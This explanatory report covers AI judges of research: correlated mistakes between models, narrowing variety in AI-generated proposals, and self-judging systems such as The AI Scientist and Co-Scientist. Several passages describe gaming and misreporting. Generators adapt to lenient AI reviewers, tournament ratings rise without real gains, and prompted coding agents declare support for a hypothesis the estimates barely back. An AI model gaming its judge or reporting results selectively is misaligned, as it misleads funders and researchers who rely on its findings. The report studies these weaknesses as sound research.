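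Correctness seems to be a weak spot of AI reviews. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.2 did worse than the top-rated human reviewer on correctness, but it made up for this by raising more significant points and backing them with more evidence. Overall, its reviews matched or beat the top-rated human's on 48.6% of papers and the lowest-rated human's on 73.4%. The two other models matched the top-rated human on only about 30%. These results are good for AI, but much less one-sided than King and Worthington's 134 wins out of 134, partly because King and Worthington compared the AI with one reviewer at a time, not with the best of several.

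### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Even an AI judge with no preference for AI writing could let flaws through if it made the same mistakes as the generator. The largest study of this is by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, who used records of how hundreds of models had answered multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models agree most of the time just because they are both right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. Their measure is

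$$A = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{both wrong})$$

One set of records covered 71 models answering questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In another set, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

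$A$ differs from the correlation $\rho$ in the formal models because it covers only questions that both AI models got wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong, so we can't use the 60% to work out how many flaws a second judge would miss. The chance figures are also easy to exceed, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who sat the same test would probably cluster on them too.

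Company names are an unreliable guide to whether two models are independent. In the 71-model data, two models from the same company matched only about 2 points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy mattered more there, and two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often. In the 349-model data, sharing a company raised the match rate by about 7 points, and the same difference in accuracy raised it by about 5. Some of the agreement among the best models could come from faulty answer keys, since two models that both give the right answer will match and be marked wrong if the key is wrong. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

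*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured similarity differently, adjusting for how accurate the two models are and using the probability each model gives to every option, not just its final choice. It found that judges favour models whose answers resemble their own. According to Kim and colleagues, it also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

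### What shared mistakes do to a judge

Kim and colleagues then used some models as judges of others, by treating the judge's own answers as the answer key. The accuracy that such a judge reports is

$$P(\text{both right}) + P(\text{both wrong}) \times A$$

Suppose a generator is right on 70% of questions and a judge on 80%, with both right on 65% and both wrong on 15%. The judge marks an answer correct if it matches its own. If their answers match in a third of the cases where both are wrong, the judge's estimate of the generator's accuracy is 65 + 5 = 70%, which happens to be correct. If they match in 60% of those cases, the estimate rises to 65 + 9 = 74%, because the judge approves more of the generator's mistakes.

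If the weaker model judges the stronger one instead, the reported figure is still 74%, but the true figure is 80%. Kim and colleagues found both effects in the real data. Judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, sometimes by a particularly large margin when the models came from the same company, and underrated models that were more accurate.

Research proposals have no answer key. An AI judge can sometimes follow a good argument that it couldn't have produced, but it could easily mark a generator's sound idea as an error if the idea contradicts what the judge treats as true.

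One possible remedy is to use a panel of different models as judges. Awuni and colleagues cite earlier work in which a diverse panel did better than single judges, but panels don't always help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 models that are each right 80% of the time would be right on more than 99% of questions.

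At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the legal questions, but on about one question in seven the correct answer was outvoted. A panel of AI judges that averaged its scores could likewise mark down a good but unusual proposal that only a few judges rated highly. A funder might do better to look at the proposals on which its AI judges disagree most, though it would need some other way to tell which judge was right.

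None of these tests used flawed research proposals. To learn whether another company's model judges such proposals independently, researchers would have to take proposals with known flaws, written by one company's model, and compare how many flaws that company's judge misses with how many other companies' judges miss. Results from multiple-choice questions may be misleading here, because spotting a bad experiment takes different skills from recalling a fact.

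The closest evidence on selection comes from hiring. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, and simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers had unrelated preferences, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a model picked at random from the 20, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable. But applying to 20 employers would have helped an applicant whom the models misjudged much less than if the employers' preferences had been unrelated. The same could happen to an unusual proposal sent to several funders that use different AI judges.

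## Experiments on the range of ideas AI systems produce

When language models choose their own research topics, they pick the same few repeatedly. Giving each run a different topic makes the proposals much more varied, although they still rarely resemble what researchers go on to publish. The evidence that different models converge on the same ideas is weaker than it first appeared, and on some tasks AI agents vary their work roughly as much as people do.

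### How to measure variety

Researchers measure variety across a whole set of proposals because reading them one at a time can't reveal diversity collapse. A set of a thousand proposals, for example, might follow only ten templates.

Most measures start by converting each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have almost nothing in common. Researchers then summarise the set in one of three ways:

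- The average distance is one minus the similarity, averaged over all pairs of texts.
- The number of distinct groups is the count that remains after merging texts whose similarity passes some cut-off.
- The Vendi score estimates how many completely different, equally common ideas would give the same variety.

To get the Vendi score, a researcher puts the similarities between all $n$ texts in a square table, divides every entry by $n$ and finds the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1. If two texts either share a template completely or have nothing in common, the eigenvalues are just the templates' shares of the set. The score is

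$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

Here is how the three measures treat some simple sets:

| Set of 1,000 proposals | Average distance | Distinct groups | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All different | 1.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ten templates, 100 proposals each | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
| One template used 991 times, nine others used once | 0.02 | 10 | 1.1 |

The average distance barely changes when a thousand ideas shrink to ten, because two random proposals still usually come from different templates. The number of groups doesn't show that one template dominates in the last row. The Vendi score detects both problems. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), five experts compared the variety of different sets. The Vendi score matched their judgments 87% of the time, and average distance 81%.

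A small trial shows how an average can hide repetition. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku to suggest one research direction for each of 24 AI researchers, given only a biography and publication titles. The average similarity between suggestions was 0.316, which looks low. But two pairs of suggestions had a similarity of at least 0.8, a cut-off for duplicates taken from Chenglei Si's work on AI-generated ideas. All four suggestions were about measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis. The suggestions mostly suited the researchers, and the trial had no human comparison, so two specialists in medical imaging might have chosen the same direction on their own.

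### AI proposals compared with later human papers

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used more than 90,000 proposals to test whether AI proposals resemble the research that people choose to do. The variety of the proposals alone doesn't show this.

1. They collected the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. Two of the areas, machine learning systems and code generation, are well established. The other two, world models (programs that learn to predict how an environment will change) and automated research, are newer.
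2. An agent running on one of six models searched this frozen library and wrote a proposal in at most 20 steps. In the main tests, each set contained 300 proposals.
3. They compared each set with the papers that researchers in the same area published between January and August 2026, 11,566 in all.

The first comparison pairs each document with its closest counterpart on the other side and measures how much their reference lists overlap.

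The second covers ideas. A model reduces each document to five parts: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, then checks each human paper against the five most similar proposals, and a part counts as matched if any of the five agrees with it. Rarer kinds of agreement count for more. If a fraction $p$ of human papers match another human paper on some part, that part has the weight

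$$w = -\log_2 p$$

In automated research, 38% of human papers shared a motivation with another paper but 3% shared a research plan, so a matching plan counts nearly four times as much as a matching motivation. However, the judge is less reliable on plans. On 40 test pairs, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators about the plan 72.5% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the approach.

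Zhong and colleagues ran the same comparisons among the human papers as a baseline. The AI sets reached about 26% of this baseline on citations and 18% on ideas, and no set reached half of it on either measure. The human baseline for ideas is low, between 10.5% and 13.9% depending on the area, because even researchers in the same field rarely choose the same approach. The AI sets therefore matched only about 2% of the human papers' content on ideas.

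One mismatch is between a human paper and an AI proposal on the same problem. Some language models divide their network into many "experts" and use a few at a time, which is slow when most of the experts don't fit in memory. The human paper, from 2026, retrained the part of the network that picks the experts so that it would reuse recent ones. The AI proposal left the network unchanged and proposed adding a separate system to predict which experts to load next. The same AI model suggested the human approach in another proposal, so it was able to produce the idea.

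Zhong and colleagues conclude that AI agents find the right problems but not the right approaches. The results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash fit this conclusion, since the model matched some of the problems in human papers but almost none of their research plans. The results for Llama 4 Scout fit it less well, since that model stayed at about a third of the human level on every part.

Part of the shortfall may come from the agents' access to literature rather than their judgment. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that someone writing a paper in August 2026 could read the papers from January, while the agents had only the literature up to 2025. The size of the AI sets does not explain the shortfall. When Zhong and colleagues enlarged some sets to as many proposals as there were human papers, up to 17 times more, matching rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level.

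Exposure to the 2026 papers did not seem to help either. The four newer models, which may have seen some of the papers in training, reached 14% of the human level on ideas, compared with about 26% for the two models trained before 2026.

### What assigned topics change

The variety of the proposals differed greatly depending on how much the agents chose for themselves. In the free condition, each agent knew only its research area. In another, each agent received its own topic from a list based on existing literature. In another, agents received assigned topics and also had access to proposals that other agents had written in an earlier round.

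The table gives the results for machine learning systems. Idea variety is the weighted share of a proposal's content that does not appear in any similar proposal in the same set.

| | Idea variety, free choice | Idea variety, topics and earlier proposals | Idea matching, free choice | Idea matching, topics and earlier proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 16.9% | 53.3% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
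| Qwen3.8-27B | 31.9% | 78.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.1% | 82.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 34.9% | 71.6% | 4.3% | 6.0% |
| K2 Horizon | 48.6% | 84.6% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Human papers | 85.0% | | 13.6% | |

Most of the variety came from the topics. With topics alone, Qwen's variety was already 74.3% and K2 Horizon's 82.8%. K2 Horizon's best figure almost equals the human one, but the comparison probably favors K2 Horizon, because the table compares 300 proposals with 5,188 papers and each document in a larger set has more chances to overlap with another.

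The templates are easy to see in the free condition. Zhong and colleagues labelled the tasks and methods in the human papers on automated research and in an equal number of DeepSeek proposals. The human papers covered 200 different tasks, while the free proposals covered 36. Three tasks made up 63% of the free proposals' task labels: testing AI agents, checking scientific claims and making AI scientists safe. When DeepSeek was given topics and earlier proposals, its proposals covered 192 tasks, although they also had more labels each.

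Even then, the proposals covered only about half of the combinations of task and method that people used, weighted by frequency. The wider coverage barely increased agreement with human ideas. An AI system can therefore produce varied proposals and still miss nearly everything that researchers in the field end up doing.

### Overlooked opportunities or weaker ideas

An AI proposal that no human paper matches could be a good idea that people have missed. To test this, Zhong and colleagues asked eleven experienced reviewers to rate 96 proposals and 96 papers without telling them which were which. Half the documents in each group had a match in the other group. Each document got two reviews, and the scores below run from 0 to 100.

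| | Overall rating | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI proposals with a matching paper | 39.2 | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| AI proposals without one | 37.9 | 61.5 | 46.6 |
| Papers with a matching AI proposal | 50.0 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| Papers without one | 49.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 |

Zhong and colleagues infer that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. The scores count against their being overlooked opportunities, because reviewers rated these proposals no better than the other AI proposals and thought them less likely to work. But the difference is modest. The two groups have almost the same overall rating, and the 7.6-point gap in expected success is less than a third of one step on the reviewers' five-step scale.

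Reviewers also may not be able to settle this, because they might give an overlooked opportunity the same low score as a weak idea. People tend to doubt that unfamiliar ideas will work, as Boudreau and colleagues' grant competition suggested. The unmatched papers' high scores don't rule this out. No AI proposal resembled those papers, but many other researchers may have been working on the same ideas, so reviewers may have found them familiar.

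The gap between the proposals and the papers is even harder to interpret. Reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, against 39% of the papers, so they could often guess the source. They also read the abstracts, and a finished paper's abstract usually reports that the method worked, which makes "expected success" easy to rate. Both problems affect matched and unmatched proposals alike, so they don't explain the difference between those two groups.

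An average can also hide a few exceptional proposals. One reviewer gave an unmatched proposal by Claude Haiku 4.5 an overall score of 75 and took it for a human paper. A funder looking for overlooked opportunities would care much more about finding such proposals than about the average.

Published papers are a poor standard of merit, and Zhong and colleagues say they use them only as a record of what people chose to pursue. Many of the 2026 papers are preprints that no journal or conference has reviewed, and AI helped to write some of them. Llama 4 Scout matched more of the human ideas than any other model, but reviewers gave it the lowest ratings. Published work also reflects what past funders and reviewers were willing to support, so a generator trained to match it would learn their caution too.

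In automated research, DeepSeek's proposals overlapped less with the literature up to 2025 than the human papers did. They repeated each other more than they repeated other work. A novelty check against published papers would pass most proposals from a generator that is narrow in this way.

### Whether different models give the same answers

Jiang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models produce similar ideas. If so, funding applicants who use different models will still get similar ideas. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models to "Write a metaphor involving time", 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In most of their tests, a single model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8, while answers to different prompts scored between 0.1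 and 0.2.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the comparison is too easy. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a length and much of their vocabulary even if they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues used responses from 43 of Jiang and colleagues' models to measure the similarity between answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. The median was between 0.70 and 0.72. Depending on how they separated the ideas, 20% or 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, so a river metaphor and a thief metaphor can count as the same answer at that threshold.

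The models still converge somewhat. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of response pairs had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs that express different ideas. The description of two clusters also overstated the variety of the responses. When Schaeffer and colleagues had an AI model label what each response compared time to, 90% of the 43 models' responses used a river and only 3% used weaving. The rest used various rare comparisons.

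It is unclear whether people would give more varied answers. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and the models' answers about time were among the least varied across the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. They started a pilot to collect human answers for comparison but dropped it because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

The study also suggests that measures based on embeddings can overstate how varied ideas are. Asking for startling imagery that avoids clichés nearly tripled one such measure, from 43.7 to 120.2, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the gain may have been in wording. A developer who uses such a measure to report that a new prompt has made research proposals more varied should also count the ideas.

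### Groups of models that talk to each other

Some designers of research systems have several agents discuss an idea, hoping that different roles will bring different views. Chen, Tong and colleagues tested this on over 10,000 research proposals. For each arrangement of agents and each of 20 topics, they ran 50 separate discussions, each of which produced one proposal. They therefore measured variety only between discussions that started from the same topic.

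Groups of agents playing junior researchers had the highest Vendi score, 8.08, and groups of experts from different disciplines had the lowest, 4.65. The experts' proposals scored slightly higher on overall quality, 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88. Chen, Tong and colleagues attribute the experts' low variety to the combination of expertise and hierarchy, since agents playing senior researchers produced more variety than juniors when everyone had equal standing.

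They call the effect "authority-induced collapse", but groups with a leader were about as concentrated as groups with no roles, so it would be just as fair to say that a leader failed to add variety. Increasing the group size from three agents to seven also added little variety, raising the Vendi score only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

The range of ideas widened from round to round within a single discussion, but separate groups drifted towards similar proposals. The narrowing was therefore visible only by comparing discussions.

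Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, studied much longer conversations with no outside input. They had three copies of a model exchange messages for 1,000 rounds without a topic or goal, and ran this experiment three times with each of five models.

The conversations' vocabulary kept growing, but their meaning stayed close to where it began. On average, the second half of a conversation was only 0.19 away in meaning from its first ten rounds. Reddit discussions matched for topic and length moved 0.14 further. This comparison probably overstates the difference between people and models, because a Reddit thread can include many people with different experiences, while the three copies share one model. "Collapse" is also a strong word for the change over time, since the variety within each stretch of conversation fell by just 0.02 on a scale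 with a maximum of 1.

Kong and colleagues then tried 13 remedies, and none reliably widened the range of meaning:

- Making word choice more random gave one model 36 times as many different words, but its distance from the starting point fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Text that random is probably mostly noise, and one stretch of noise resembles another.
- Mixing models from different companies, adding more copies and changing the prompts made no reliable difference.
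- Training a model to reward variety did make separate conversations differ, but only because each one decayed into its own repeated nonsense.
- Injecting outside material every 30 rounds didn't help either. In the formal models, fresh material stopped the narrowing, but there it made up a fixed share of every round, while these disturbances were brief and the agents kept their memory of the earlier conversation.

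Most remedies had only three runs per model, so the tests could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Chen, Tong and colleagues attribute the narrowing to how the agents interact, but Kong and colleagues saw the same early drift and slowdown when a single model continued its own text, which suggests that interaction isn't necessary. Both could be right, since a model that keeps building on its own output may narrow its range of ideas anyway, and some group structures may narrow it further.

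Chen, Tong and colleagues' results are more directly relevant to research because their agents wrote proposals. Kong and colleagues' agents had nothing to read or test. A research system that gets new experimental results each round is in a much better position than those agents, although one that only reads its own archive is close to their setup.

### Varied methods on a fixed question

The best contrary evidence comes from data analysis. Breznau and colleagues gave 73 research teams the same data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, running each 20 times with no memory of earlier runs. They compared the results with those of 20 randomly sampled human teams.

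| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of the analysis | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Typical overlap in method between two versions | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Largest set of identical versions | 3 | 18 | 17 |
| Used the 13 countries from the original study | 25% | 50% | 30% |
| Estimates consistent with no effect | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |

The overlap is the number of choices that two versions share, divided by the total number of different choices the two make, so 1 would mean identical methods. Claude Code tried three times as many versions as the human teams, and any two of its versions differed about as much as two human ones. Its plans also included checks that no human plan in the sample mentioned, such as repeating the analysis leaving out one country each time.

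Alizadeh and colleagues' claim that Codex also matched human diversity is true only of the number of versions, because Codex's versions were much more alike. Both agents also rarely used the wider sets of countries, and the choice of countries accounted for much of the disagreement among the human teams. A quarter of the human teams used a type of model designed for data grouped by country and year. Claude Code used one in a single run, and Codex never did.

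So AI agents don't always settle on one standard method. Still, a human had already chosen the question and the data, the choices that narrowed most in *IdeaTaste*.

A prompt could change the agents' conclusions despite their varied methods. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to pick the results that best fitted the hypothesis, the share of Claude Code runs that declared support for it rose from 10% to 90%, even though the estimates barely changed. The number of Codex runs declaring support rose only from three to five.

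### Which tasks narrow

The range of ideas narrows most when a task leaves the subject open. Each run starts from the same instructions and the same probabilities, so separate runs tend to make the same choice. Giving models more information doesn't necessarily widen the range. In one condition of *IdeaTaste*, agents saw a list of the most common tasks and methods in their area, with the share of 2025 papers that used each, which they could have used to avoid crowded subjects. The list made little difference to DeepSeek's proposals, which covered 39 tasks with it and 36 without it, probably because every agent read the same list and reacted in the same way.

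The range of contribution types narrows too. Researchers publish datasets, theories, arguments and studies of existing systems as well as new methods, but in every area and condition, at least 99% of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's proposals were for new methods. Assigning topics made no difference, since a topic doesn't specify what kind of work to do.

The range of AI output narrows less on tasks where the options are well known and trying several of them counts as good practice. Textbooks recommend checking a statistical result in many ways, so an agent can vary its methods by following convention. A set of checks can be thorough without being original, and Claude Code's 1,058 versions don't show that it would have chosen a question nobody else had asked.

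Funders probably have less reason to worry about narrowing when applicants use AI than when an AI system picks its own research questions. Applicants bring their own backgrounds and interests to the model, which work a bit like assigned topics. In Xu and colleagues' trial, biographies and publication titles were enough to produce 22 distinct directions for 24 people. An AI system working on its own lacks this variety of starting points unless its developers supply it.

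## AI research systems that judge their own ideas

Several working systems now generate research ideas and decide which ones to pursue. Most published tests of these systems grade outputs one at a time, which can't reveal diversity collapse. In a September 2026 study that tracked variety over hundreds of rounds, the range of ideas narrowed even though the system chose between them mostly by running code rather than by using a model's ratings.

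### How The AI Scientist works

The best-known of these systems is The AI Scientist, which Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe in a *Nature* article, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. It works only on machine learning, where a computer can carry out the experiments. One version starts from code that a person supplies, and a newer version writes its own. A run has four phases:

1. **Ideas.** A model builds an archive of research ideas in a field that the user names. In the older version, each new idea is a variation on ideas already in the archive, and the model scores it from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. The system then searches the literature and discards ideas that are too close to published work.
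2. **Experiments.** The newer version tries many variations of an experiment, arranged as the branches of a tree. A model chooses which branches to extend, using the measured results and the quality of the plots. At the end of each stage, a model picks the most promising branch and drops the others.
3. **Writing.** The system fills in a conference template section by section and searches for papers to cite.
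4. **Review.** An AI judge called the Automated Reviewer writes five reviews of the finished paper, then combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

In the first two phases, the system's judgments affect its own later work, because the archive shapes later ideas and the choice of branch determines which experiments come next. Lu and colleagues instead use the final review to compare versions of the system, and report that papers scored higher with newer models and more computing time. A developer who chose models and settings by these scores would gradually adapt the generator to produce papers that the reviewer rates highly.

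The next step would be for the system to learn from its own papers. In UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), co-author Jeff Clune looks forward to communities of AI agents in which each discovery builds on the system's earlier ones.

### How good the Automated Reviewer is

Lu and colleagues tested the AI reviewer by comparing its decisions on past ICLR papers with the conference's. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and rejected papers that it rejects. The reviewer scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024, some of which the model may have seen in training, and 66% on papers from 2025, which it can't have seen. They compared this with the NeurIPS experiment, in which two human committees judged the same papers. One committee also scored 66% when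 measured against the other's decisions.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the reviewer performs about as well as people. But the equal scores hide opposite mistakes:

| | Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers | Second human committee |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts papers that the conference accepted | 83% | 48% |
| Accepts papers that the conference rejected | 52% | 17% |

The human committee mostly erred by rejecting papers, while the Automated Reviewer mostly erred by accepting them. These errors might be equally harmful at a conference, but in a closed loop the Automated Reviewer's leniency is the bigger danger because approved papers can become the basis for later work. The Automated Reviewer also reads only the finished paper, not the experiment logs, and doesn't search the literature.

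*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the article with a supplement, shows how much the leniency depends on the model. GPT-4o accepted 12% of the papers that the conference had accepted and 3% of those it had rejected. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 97% and 74%, respectively. The system's earlier version, described in *The AI Scientist* (2024), used GPT-4o for its review tests. This might explain why, in an independent test reported in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), the reviewer rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four of the five that human reviewers had accepted.

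Telling the current reviewer to reject when uncertain cut its approval of rejected papers from 45% to 18% and of accepted papers from 85% to 59%, so balanced accuracy barely changed. Ho and colleagues found the same trade-off when they used strict prompts to evaluate proposals.

Combining five reviews instead of using one seemed to help, though the error margins are wide. All five reviews come from the same model with the same prompt, so combining them doesn't remove any preference they share.

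### One paper out of three

Lu and colleagues also submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR workshop on negative results, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One paper got scores of 6, 7 and 6, and the organisers said they would probably have accepted it. The team withdrew it, as planned. The other two papers scored too low to be accepted.

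The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The team's own researchers read all three papers and judged that none was good enough for the main conference.

People did much of the selecting. According to Yamada and colleagues, the team chose two ideas from a pool of 25 and one from a pool of 136. They then chose among several attempts at the experiments and several drafts, as many as 24 for one paper, but nobody edited the text. They looked for feasible ideas that suited the workshop, code that tested the idea correctly, and clean formatting.

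Lu and colleagues point out that the system would have generated the three papers without this filtering, along with many others. However, the success rate of one in three applies only to papers that people had picked. The workshop result therefore shows that the generator can produce an acceptable paper, but not whether the system's own judge could have found it.

With its usual prompt, the Automated Reviewer rated all three papers below the acceptance threshold. After the team adjusted the prompt to a workshop's standards, it passed only the paper that the human reviewers liked. This is only a small piece of evidence, because a reviewer that picked one of the three at random would have chosen the same paper a third of the time.

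Lu and colleagues describe the system's ideas as diverse, but the article's main results are about the quality of individual papers. To learn whether the judging narrows the ideas, researchers would have to compare the archive early and late in long runs with and without the model's own scores.

### Google's tournament of hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist suggests hypotheses and experiments for a scientist to test. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe it as a group of agents built on the company's Gemini models. A scientist states a goal, and one agent generates hypotheses while another criticises them. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in a tournament, partly by simulating a scientific debate. An "evolution" agent refines hypotheses, and the tournament results guide the next round without any model being retrained.

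The tournament uses Elo ratings, a system invented for chess. In the standard version, the chance that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings. A lead of 200 points means a 76% chance of winning. After each match the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected.

Across 203 research goals, hypotheses from later in a run had higher ratings than earlier ones, with no sign of levelling off. Gottweis and colleagues call this self-improvement, and note that the system doesn't directly aim for a high rating. But unlike chess ratings, which are based on the results of games, these ratings are based on which hypothesis a model prefers. If the ranking agent favoured detailed proposals and the evolution agent kept adding detail, the ratings would rise even if the science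 didn't improve.

The same caution applies to the finding that Co-Scientist's hypotheses overtook human experts' "best guess" answers on 15 biomedical problems, because the ratings came from Co-Scientist's own system.

The outside evidence is better, though limited. Experts judged the output for 11 problems without knowing which system had produced it, and on average they rated Co-Scientist's hypotheses highest for novelty and impact. Laboratory tests on cells also supported some of its suggestions for treating a type of leukaemia.

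In another case, the system explained how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species by using the tails of different viruses. This matched an unpublished discovery by the researchers who set the question. So an AI tournament can pick out a correct idea that isn't in the literature. However, experts took part in all the laboratory projects, and a success doesn't show how many good hypotheses lost in the tournament.

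Gottweis and colleagues track the ratings of the best hypothesis and the ten best in each part of a run. Those ratings would be just as high if all ten hypotheses were versions of one idea. The system has an agent that measures how closely hypotheses are related, so its developers could chart variety alongside the ratings.

Some newer systems use similar contests for evaluation. *EvoSci* (2026) gave a model pairs of ideas and told it that a top AI conference had accepted one and rejected the other. The idea the model picked as the accepted one got a point. This rewards ideas for resembling what conferences already accept.

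### Feedback through training

In The AI Scientist and Co-Scientist, the judge influences what the system keeps, but the underlying models stay the same. CycleResearcher, a system from 2024, is the clearest case of feedback through training. One model writes papers, and another, trained on human conference reviews, scores them. The developers then train the writing model to favour the kinds of paper that scored well, and it will continue to favour them even when the scoring model is not in use. If the developers repeat the training, even a slight preference for conventional papers could compound from round to round, as in the formal models.

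CycleResearcher's main results are the scores its papers received in simulated reviews. Training on a reviewer's scores should raise those scores whether or not the research improves, so a test of such a system needs judges that played no part in its training. Goel and colleagues used human experts to test their model for writing research plans. To measure narrowing, developers would also need to compare the range of topics and methods before and after each round of training.

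### A conference with AI authors and AI reviewers

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI as first author but allowed human co-authors. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), who organised it, report the results in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*.

The organisers received 315 submissions, 62 of which were incomplete. Three AI reviewers scored the other 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to human experts, who didn't see the AI reviews. After considering both sets of reviews, the organisers accepted 48 papers, 19% of the complete submissions.

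| AI reviewer | Average score | Average distance from the human expert's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The organisers gave all three models the same reviewing instructions, which they had tuned on ICLR papers to match human scores. Even so, Gemini's scores were nearly two points higher than GPT-5's on average. Gemini's review described one paper as "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that the paper reported only positive results. The AI reviewers also found real errors, such as a statistic that differed between the text and a table.

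The AI reviewers gave different average scores but tended to rank papers in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.48. This agreement could reflect the papers' quality or the reviewers' shared preferences. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* reports that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21.0% of the points they raised about a paper, against 3.1% for pairs of humans. Three AI reviewers may therefore provide much less information than three independent reviewers would.

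The human experts could catch weak papers that the AI reviewers had rated highly. But they never saw the 174 papers that the AI reviewers had scored below 4, so the conference's results can't show whether any good or unusual work was among them.

The selection did not appear to favour work with a greater AI contribution. Papers whose authors reported at least 95% AI contribution at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that better work involved more human input. However, the difference could be due to chance, and humans made the final decisions.

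The conference covers a single round, so it can't show how AI reviewing changes what authors submit next. But some developers want to learn from such reviews. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) explains that its team submitted to the conference to get feedback from the AI reviewers.

### Loops that test ideas by running code

To measure variety over many rounds, researchers need a full record of what a system proposed. *Autonomous Research Agents* found that developers had released the code for 83% of the 24 systems it examined, but had released the records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

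In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the loops themselves and logged everything. In each round, a model suggested a change to a program, a computer ran the changed program for up to five minutes, and the loop kept the change if a test score improved. The model could see a summary of past rounds. Three of the four tasks were to train or adjust a small language model, and the fourth was to improve the instructions given to one. A model helped to score the results on the instruction-following task, while the other three tasks used an external check.

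When He and colleagues grouped the accepted changes by purpose, the number of groups fell by 50% to 70% over 500 rounds, even though the text of the code looked as varied as ever. On one task, they sorted the changes into nine categories and measured how evenly they were spread. Between rounds 30 and 300, the variety fell from the equivalent of 5.8 equally common categories to 3.3.

On the task of training a small model from scratch, the loop began with a mix of changes to the model's design, data and training settings. By round 200, 74% of the accepted changes in the logs adjusted the learning rate (how fast the model learns) or related settings. The loop raised one of these settings from 200 to 240 and later lowered it to 220.

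He and colleagues also tested the programs on related tasks that the loop hadn't used for scoring. After 300 rounds, the gains inside the loop were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as the gains on these held-out tasks. The table shows the held-out gains implied by their results.

| Task | Gain inside the loop | Held-out gain | Held-out gain from random changes | Held-out gain with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
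| Training a small model (fall in error) | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.057 | 0.108 |
| Following instructions (points) | 8.9 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
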